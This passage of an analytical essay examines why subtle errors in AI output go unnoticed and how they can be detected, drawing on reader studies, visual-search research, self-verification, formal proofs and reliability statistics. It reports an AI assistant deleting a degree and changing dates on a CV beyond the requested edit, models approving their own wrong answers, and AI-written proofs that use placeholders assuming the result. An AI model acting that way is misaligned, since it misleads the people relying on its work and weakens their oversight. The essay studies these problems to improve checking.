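| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Estimated share who noticed the planted error | Average agreement with the AI's verdict, 1 to 7 |
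|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.5% | – | 4.21 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 28% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 63% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 60% | 3.38 |

Readers noticed omissions less than half as often as the other errors, and an omission barely reduced their agreement with the verdict. AI models that did the same task also caught omissions far less reliably than contradictions and inventions.

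The wording of the question may have made the gap look larger than it is. Someone who notices that an explanation skips a step might call it incomplete without thinking that it contains "a factual or logical error". Moral questions are also especially difficult, because readers have no answer key and may accept an argument uncritically if they like its conclusion. The figures could be quite different for arithmetic or a legal deadline.

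The study shows how a change in the mix of errors can lower the share that people catch. It doesn't show that stronger models make subtler errors, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. Suppose a system makes omissions, contradictions and inventions equally often. Based on the share of readers who reported an error for each type, people would catch 58% of the system's errors on average. If developers eliminated the contradictions and inventions, the rate would fall to 39%, even though omissions would be no harder to notice than before. Real systems may be heading that way, because omissions were already the most common error when Park and colleagues examined ordinary explanations from six AI models that handle pictures.

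A reader's knowledge of the subject can make up for this. Investor.bg, retelling the Wall Street Journal's April 2026 article, describes how Vanessa Culver asked Claude to add some keywords to the top of her CV. Claude also deleted her master's degree, changed the name of her university and altered some of her employment dates. She noticed because she knew her own career. An employer reading the CV would have had no reason to suspect that a degree was missing.

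The experiment by Wen and colleagues is still the best evidence that errors themselves can become more convincing to people. People caught a smaller share of errors even on the same questions, although the training rewards were flawed.

### What rarity does to attention

Pratik Verma, whose company Okahu helps people use AI tools better, told the Journal that output that is mostly right and only sometimes wrong is the most dangerous, because people know they can't trust a system that is always wrong. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem for two decades, mostly with pictures.

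In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. People missed the tool far more often when few of the pictures contained one. The pictures were no harder, so the difference came from how people searched. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

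People seem to miss rare targets for two reasons. They stop searching sooner, which *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes to a low "quitting threshold", and they want more evidence before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and say "absent" faster. They also raise fewer false alarms, as expected if they want more evidence before saying "present".

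Training and experience don't stop people from missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later examined all 100 in one session, where half the cases were cancers. Expert readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the daily work than in the session.

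Some of these misses are motor errors. A person who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times may press it again before registering what they saw. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that such habits explain the effect in some circumstances. Someone reviewing a contract has time to go back, so this part of the effect probably matters less for AI output.

People can miss a larger share of errors when errors become rarer, but even when this effect is strongest, they usually miss fewer errors in total. Suppose people miss 10% of errors when half of the outputs are wrong, and 40% when one output in a hundred is wrong. The number of missed errors still falls from 50 per 1,000 outputs to 4.

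When errors are very rare, a lower chance of noticing each one can offset more of the benefit of having fewer. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched luggage for 78 forbidden items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

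| How often there is something to find | Share missed | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (illustration) | 10% | 50 |
| 1% (illustration) | 40% | 4 |
| 1% (luggage game) | 8% | 0.8 |
| 0.15% (luggage game) | 73% | 1.1 |

At the two boundary rates in the game, the rarer item gets past players slightly more often, even though it appears nearly seven times less often. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But Stephen Mitroff, who studied the players, thinks they adjusted to how often each item appeared and gave less attention to the ones they hardly ever saw. If reviewers of AI output do the same, they will keep catching the invented dates they have learned to expect and miss an unfamiliar error that appears once a year. Rare failures would then be easy for users to overlook as well as slow for developers to fix.

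Telling people to try harder may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that researchers tried to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing slower answers. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms.

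All of this concerns pictures, and reading is different. A lawyer reviewing a draft thinks about its content and can look things up, whereas a baggage screener has a few seconds for each bag. Researchers could fairly easily test how much carries over to reading. They could plant the same twenty errors among 40 AI-written contracts for one group of lawyers and among 2,000 for another, and compare how many each group found.

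### Using a tool more as its errors get rarer

People who see fewer errors also use a tool more, which exposes them to more of the errors that remain. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They bid an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

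The bids changed much less than the error rate did. A 50-cent reward is worth 45 cents with a tool that succeeds nine times in ten, and 25 cents with one that succeeds half the time. The fair price was therefore 80% higher for the best tool than for the worst, but the bids were about 29% higher. However, participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's.

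The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the bids differed by only a cent or two, which could have been due to chance. So a tool that makes mistakes on simple work may not lose much business as a result. The experiment measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not how carefully they checked its output, so it supports the view that use grows as errors decline but provides no direct evidence about attention.

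### Accepting answers unexamined

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, come closer to measuring attention. They gave people puzzles that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

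In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

Some of these people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Participants without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, and those who could consult a faulty one solved 31.5%. The wrong advice therefore lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 14 percentage points, which is a large drop but much smaller than one might infer from the 79.8% figure. Having the chatbot also made people about 12 points more confident, even though roughly half of its answers were wrong.

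Another of the experiments is the best evidence here that the share of errors people catch can change while the errors stay the same. One group of online participants got 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. Another group got neither the bonus nor the feedback. When the chatbot was wrong, the first group rejected its answer 42.3% of the time and the second group 20.0%. Both groups saw the same kinds of wrong answer, so the difference came from the participants. The first group was also slightly more willing to follow the chatbot when it was right, so they had become better at telling good answers from bad ones, not just more suspicious.

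We can't tell whether the money or the feedback had more effect. If it was mainly the feedback, the result is less encouraging for a future with rare errors. Participants found out within a few puzzles that the chatbot was unreliable. With a system that is wrong once in a hundred times, people would mostly learn from honest feedback that trusting it had worked.

Time pressure may matter less than reports suggest. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people followed wrong AI answers 72.3% of the time with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle and 74.6% without it. They solved fewer puzzles under the limit, with or without AI help. Investor.bg says the study found that people accept AI answers more readily when they are short of time, but that is part of Shaw and Nave's theory, and this experiment didn't support it.

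Professionals checking work in their own field should do better than volunteers solving riddles, but they can lose some of their skill. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at diagnosing without it. Such a doctor would catch fewer of the AI's errors, even when concentrating hard.

### Models that flag their own doubts

Errors would be easier to catch if models sounded unsure when they were likely to be wrong. To test the effect of tone, Park and colleagues rewrote explanations to sound unsure, with phrases such as "might" and "it seems", or confident, with phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt". A confident tone lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. If half of readers would report an error in a neutral text, 38% would report it in a confident one. Readers agreed with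 the AI's verdict and trusted it about as much as they did when the tone was neutral, so they apparently checked less without being more persuaded.

A warning tone helps readers notice errors only if agents use it on the answers that are more likely to be wrong, and the Princeton results on GAIA provide little evidence that agents are getting better at this.

When nobody has time to check everything, it can help if the AI flags documents that may contain errors, even if the flags are imprecise. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 documents, of which 50 contain an error, and the staff can check 200 thoroughly enough to catch nine errors in ten. If they choose the 200 at random, they will check about 10 faulty documents and catch about 9 errors. If they instead check 200 that the AI flagged, and these include 30 of the faulty ones, they will catch about 27.

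Flags also raise the error rate among the documents that people check, from 5% to 15% in this example, which should help keep those people alert. The other 800 documents still contain 20 errors, or one in 40. If readers assume that unflagged documents are safe, they will be less likely to notice those errors than if the AI had flagged nothing.

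## How hard-to-notice errors are found in practice

If a model doesn't flag a faulty document, the fault goes unnoticed unless someone finds it another way. A person can read a document in a few minutes but can miss a lot. More thorough methods can take an expert days, and people notice some errors only after years of use.

### Reading the output

A careful reader can spot a contradiction or an impossible number without checking another source, but many errors have no such flaw. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an audit of Apple's on-device model, found that none of 15 visible features on its own separated the model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones. The paper also describes a program trained to tell the two apart using all 15 features together.

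They scored the program by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The program reached only 0.55 on answers from Apple's model.

Suppose errors are rare and a reviewer has time to check only the most suspicious tenth of all answers. With an AUROC of 0.55, that tenth would contain about 13% of the errors, compared with 10% if the reviewer chose at random. (This assumes that the suspicion scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.)

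The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and did not help identify errors (AUROC 0.47). Answer length helped somewhat on school mathematics problems (AUROC 0.68), but hardly at all on factual questions.

Errors were about as hard to detect in Google's Gemma, which scored 0.542, as in Apple's model, which scored 0.548, so the problem isn't unique to Apple. The auditors claim that the errors of Apple's model were harder to detect than those of three other small models, including Gemma, but their figures don't quite support this.

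The 15 features describe how an answer looks rather than what it claims. A reader who knows the subject can also use that knowledge to check the answer, as Vanessa Culver could when Claude deleted the master's degree from her CV.

### Asking several times

A model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one when asked again. The auditors therefore had Apple's model answer each question five times and decline to answer if its responses differed too much.

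They first tried the method on 76 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. The share of questions the model answered with a confident invention fell from 75% to 3%, and it correctly declined the rest. The method's drawbacks appear on ordinary factual questions. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the audit.

| Result on 103 factual questions | One attempt | Five attempts compared |
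|---|---|---|
| Right | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong | 59 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 74 |

The comparison removed 54 wrong answers and 20 right ones. It also took five times as much computing, which drains a phone's battery. A developer could use the method only for important questions or accept answers with less agreement.

Disagreement between attempts also predicted errors much better than anything visible in a single answer, with an AUROC of 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on mathematics. At 0.75, the reviewer who checks the most suspicious tenth of answers would find about 37% of the errors instead of 13%.

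Asking a model the same question several times exposes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a model answers only when all five attempts agree. If it gives a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, all five attempts will agree on that answer about once in 400 questions. If it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, all five will agree on it 95% of the time, and 20 attempts would all agree on it 82% of the time.

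Apple's model still gave 29 answers, and five of them, about one in six, were wrong. The comparison had not caught these errors, so most of them were probably systematic.

### Asking another model

A different model may not share the first one's systematic errors, but many systems save money by having a model check its own work. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, shows how badly self-checking can fail.

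Six small open models answered questions about medical images, such as which side of the body a finding was on. In a fresh session, each model then judged whether its own answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

The researchers also had every model judge the other models' wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors generally were. The odds ratios ranged from 2.3 to 8.5. For a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, a ratio of 2.3 would mean accepting 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.5 would mean accepting 93%.

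Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. But a model checking whether a shadow is on the left lung has to read the image again, and if it misread the image the first time, it will probably do so again. When the researchers hid the wrong answer from the model and had it start over, it made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time.

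A narrower question worked better. When a fresh attempt disagreed with the original answer, for example by giving "right" instead of "left", the researchers asked a new session which side the shadow was on, without showing it either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also rejected 12% of the correct ones. By the study's counts, more than half of the answers that remained accepted were wrong.

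These models are much weaker than the best commercial ones, and medical images are a hard test. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images.

Different models often make the same mistakes, so checking one company's model with another's catches fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

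Any checker that works out its own answer and compares will approve a wrong answer when it has made the same mistake, and reject a right answer when its own is wrong. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Models agreed on their errors even more often in a recent test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

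But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Disagreement between models is therefore more useful for flagging questions to check than for choosing answers by majority vote. If a law firm sent every question on which the models disagreed to a lawyer, only errors on the other 1.6% of questions could go unnoticed. The lawyer would also receive many questions that the majority had answered correctly, and one weak model that often disagreed could make the flags useless.

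The checking method can matter more than how new the model is. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a draft proof that passed twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A specialised checker called OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places.

In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted and another AI system had reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. These cases show that a long run of clean AI reviews can be weak evidence that a proof is correct, especially if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Because the cases were selected as successes, they don't show how many errors OSVerify misses.

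### AI critics for human reviewers

An AI critic can also point out a possible error and let a person decide whether it is one. False alarms then do less harm, because the reviewer can check the passage and dismiss them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read AI-written critiques.

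By 2026, AI models were finding errors that specialists had missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people had translated into a formal language and then reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the translations for mistakes, and the researchers checked what the models found. Eleven of the 50 translations were wrong. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

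The human review had therefore missed errors in at least 22% of the translations. Nobody has found another error since the researchers released the corrected set, though this may be partly because few people have looked.

AI critics also help with less exact work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. One scientist noted that an AI review had raised a major issue that none of the human reviewers had. Others called a criticism reasonable but admitted they were not experts in the method it concerned. Someone without that expertise has to judge the criticism by how convincing it sounds, which is the problem the critic was supposed to solve.

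At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, organisers tried AI reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. When researchers planted errors in published papers, the system also caught more of them than the underlying model did alone. But it misread some equations and tables, and it had trouble telling serious problems from minor ones, so a reviewer who gets a long list of complaints may overlook the important one.

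AI help doesn't always make people better at catching errors. In the experiment Illingworth describes, people caught fewer wrong answers with an AI assistant than on their own. This may be because an assistant can reassure people about a wrong answer, whereas a critic that only lists problems gives them more to check.

### Planting known errors

An employer who sees only the errors that reviewers catch can't tell how many the reviewers miss. The employer can estimate this by slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers find. The FindTheFlaws study inserted errors this way in several fields, and also used errors that AI models had made on their own. Experts judged the material without knowing in advance which parts were wrong.

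| Material | Source of the errors | Wrong items caught | Right items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short computer programs | Planted with GPT-4's help | 98% | 99% |
| Surgical arguments, by sentence | Made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 90% | 92% |
| Legal arguments, by sentence | Made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 82% | 96% |
| Answers to medical exam questions | Made by GPT-4 | 44% | 92% |

GPT-4 put bugs into working programs, and the researchers chose bugs that GPT-4 then failed to spot. Human programmers still caught almost all of them. The programmers had to supply an input that would make a faulty program fail, which probably helped, because they couldn't do that just by deciding that the code looked wrong.

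The clinicians had no such test for the medical answers. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, far longer than most people spend checking a chatbot's answer, but they caught only 44% of the wrong answers. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers left out 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians had reached the official answer. The official answer may have been wrong in some of these, however.

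People can reject a wrong answer without finding what is wrong with it. On a subset of the flawed medical answers, a clinician identified the problem given in the reference explanation only 34% of the time. Someone who rejects an answer for the wrong reason may then change a part that was right.

Partway through, the researchers warned the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%. The other clinicians, who split the questions among themselves, agreed with it on 54% both before and after, so the warning evidently affected only some of the clinicians.

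The table also shows why the choice of planted errors matters. A firm that plants invented dates will learn how well its staff catch those, but the same staff may be much worse at catching a missing clause. Real errors that someone has already found make better tests, though they leave out errors that everyone has missed.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument. The checking program for Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before, so a polished style doesn't help an invalid step pass.

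Such checking used to be very slow. Researchers took more than a decade to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, finishing in 2014, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids. Formalising and verifying that proof took 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

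AI can also use Lean to check human work. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a kit in which AI agents translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean. The kit found every published error in three papers and raised no false alarms. One run took 154 minutes and cost about $36. But the kit's developers already knew about the errors, and they chose papers whose mathematics Lean's main library could mostly express.

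On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign invalidated the argument in one of them, and the other two depended on that one. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs.

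News reports disagree about who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found the problems.

The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this figure excludes errors that nobody found or that OpenAI quickly repaired. OSVerify examined eleven OpenAI preprints on central mathematical problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions survived revision. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about results without a Lean proof.

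Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one error spread through several manuscripts. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he argues that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

Lean verifies only the formal proof that someone gives it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. So the problem is probably still solved, but the Lean check doesn't show that the argument in the paper is correct.

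The formal statement can also differ from the claim that people care about. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework in physics, exists. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a fiercely critical blog post, argues that the released Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the related million-dollar prize problem excludes. If so, the announcement could be misleading even if every step of the proof is valid.

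People have far less to read when they check only the statement. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured an earlier OpenAI release of ten proofs and found 379 times as much proof as statement. But checking even a short statement may require a specialist who reads Lean fluently and is willing to spend days on it. As of 2 October, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections.

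Someone also has to check that the proof contains no shortcuts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an audit of 44 AI-written proofs that Lean had accepted. The auditors rejected 19 for using a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Some formal statements are also true only because nothing can meet their conditions, so proving them establishes nothing useful.

Even a correct Lean proof may be hard for people to learn from if it contains intermediate claims that make it longer. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that 40% of OpenAI's formal proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Lean's main library.

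### Errors that surface in use

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs, so many errors are found only when somebody relies on them. Courts are unusually good at exposing invented cases because opposing lawyers look up each other's citations. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

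A citation error is easier to miss when the source is real. In 2025, lawyers defending Anthropic in a copyright case used Claude to format a reference in an expert's statement. The article existed and the link worked, but Claude gave the wrong title and authors. The lawyers' check didn't catch the error.

Errors like this should make up a growing share of the total, since new models almost never invent references. But court records could hide this change. Suppose opponents notice 90% of invented cases but only 20% of real cases that a brief misdescribes. If judges then record 80 invented cases and 20 misdescribed ones, the briefs contained about 89 invented and 100 misdescribed. Misdescribed cases would already be more common in the briefs, but they would make up only a fifth of the recorded errors.

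Comparing a medical tool's predictions with patients' outcomes can reveal errors that doctors don't notice in individual cases. Epic, which supplies hospital record systems, sold a tool that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays. The tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it distinguished patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't, was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

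When a patient gets no alert, the doctor has no reason to suspect a problem with the tool. If the patient then develops sepsis, the doctor treats it and may never check whether the tool should have issued an alert. The failures became clear only when somebody counted them across thousands of patients.

Some errors produce no outcomes that can be counted. In 2013, David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, discovered that certain Xerox scanners were changing digits in the documents they copied. To save memory, the scanners stored one image of a character and reused it for others that looked similar, so a 6 could become an 8. The digits were sharp, so nothing on the page suggested a bad copy.

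Kriesel learned of the problem from a building plan on which three rooms of different sizes all had an area of 14.13 square metres. The scanners had been making such errors for about eight years. In a list of prices or measurements, with no drawing to check the numbers against, a reader could have found the error only by comparing the copy with the original.

### What unchanged revert rates show

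Software companies watch for reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble. Reverts are easy to count and seem to be a way to tell whether AI-written code is making products worse.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The average developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

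The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. But the way people checked the code had changed a great deal.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Total output had grown 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing it had grown only 1.5 times. A similar change seems to be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had per thousand lines in early 2024, and 46% as many for other code.

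An unchanged revert rate could mean that AI-written changes are as good as the old ones. It could also mean that they contain more faults and people notice fewer of them, since somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it. Roughly,

revert rate = share of changes with a serious fault × share of those faults that people notice and undo.

Suppose the company used to merge 1,000 changes a month and now merges 3,100.

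| | Changes with a serious fault | Faults noticed and undone | Revert rate | Faulty changes left each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5% | 40% | 2% | 30 |
| Now, if quality and noticing are the same | 5% | 40% | 2% | 93 |
| Now, if faults double and noticing halves | 10% | 20% | 2% | 248 |

All three rows have the same revert rate. Even in the hopeful case, the number of faults left in the code each month triples because the company produces so much more of it.

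The flat rate does rule out some bad outcomes. If AI-written changes had often crashed the product, customers would have complained, and engineers would have reverted many more of them, whether or not anyone had reviewed the code. He et al. similarly see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts miss many defects and don't show whether code is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

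Their other measures are mixed. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, while all pull requests had grown 1.8 times. This could mean that AI was introducing more bugs, or that engineers had more time to fix old ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same collection of code than to add a feature there, which is slight evidence against the first explanation. But a subtle fault may take longer than two weeks to cause trouble.

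The company could learn more by having engineers thoroughly test a few hundred randomly chosen changes from before and after the switch to AI, without telling them which period each change came from. This would take much more work than counting reverts, but it would find faults that nobody had yet noticed.

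## How one could know that errors have gone

If the company's engineers thoroughly tested 300 randomly chosen changes and found no serious fault, as many as one change in a hundred could still contain one. A clean result only limits how high the failure rate can be, and the limit depends on how many outputs people checked and what share of errors they would have caught.

### What a clean record proves

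Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of its attempts. The chance that *n* independent attempts all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the limit at the failure rate for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

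*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

The rule assumes that the checker notices every failure. If the checker catches only a share *c* of failures, it finds them in a share *p* × *c* of outputs, so the limit on *p* becomes 3/(*n* × *c*).

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean outputs needed if checkers catch every error | If they catch half | If they catch a quarter |
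|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |

Checking on this scale takes a lot of time. The clinicians in the FindTheFlaws study caught 44% of wrong medical answers and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. At those rates, showing that a chatbot gets fewer than one medical answer in 10,000 wrong would require checking about 68,000 answers. That would take one doctor 33,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work.

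The catch rate is also uncertain. If an employer plants 20 errors and the reviewers find five, the best estimate is 25%, but the true rate could be as low as about 10%. At that rate, the employer would need nearly 290,000 clean outputs instead of 120,000. If reviewers never catch a particular kind of error, no number of clean outputs can show that it is rare.

The tests must also resemble the work the system will do later. Asking one question 30,000 times reveals little about other questions. A developer who releases a new model also has to repeat at least some of the tests.

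An error count also has to include failed attempts. OpenAI withdrew only three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts, but the model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to the blogger Zvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model didn't solve, Infobae reports. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model produced a wrong proof that OpenAI discarded.

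A model can score close to perfect on a small test and still have a substantial error rate. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath corresponds to one miss in 41 unpublished problems. A model that fails 11% of such problems would still score at least that high about one time in 20.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common target for critical flight software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not demonstrate such reliability. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among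 the versions decides the output, because nobody could show that the versions would fail independently.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has worked for *t* hours without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it, the chance that it works for another *s* hours is

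*t*/(*t* + *s*).

The same formula can be applied to answers instead of hours. A chatbot that has given 30,000 answers without an error has an even chance of giving the next 30,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of giving the next 300,000 without one. Evidence about how a system works inside can justify higher odds, but engineers understand language models much less well than they understand ordinary software.

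*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, almost the distance calculated for a record with no deaths. Waymo drove most of those miles carrying passengers, and its software changed along the way.

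AI developers can also learn from use, but a wrong sentence in a report may never come to light, as a fatal crash does.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two people who check the same work separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests a catch rate of one half. If 30 errors are half of the total, there are 60:

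estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so they missed about 10. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

The estimate is right only if the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the easy errors. Suppose a set of documents contains 60 easy errors and 60 hard ones, and each reviewer catches 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

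| | Actual errors | Found by each reviewer | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 48 | 38.4 |
| Hard | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 120 | 54 | 39 |

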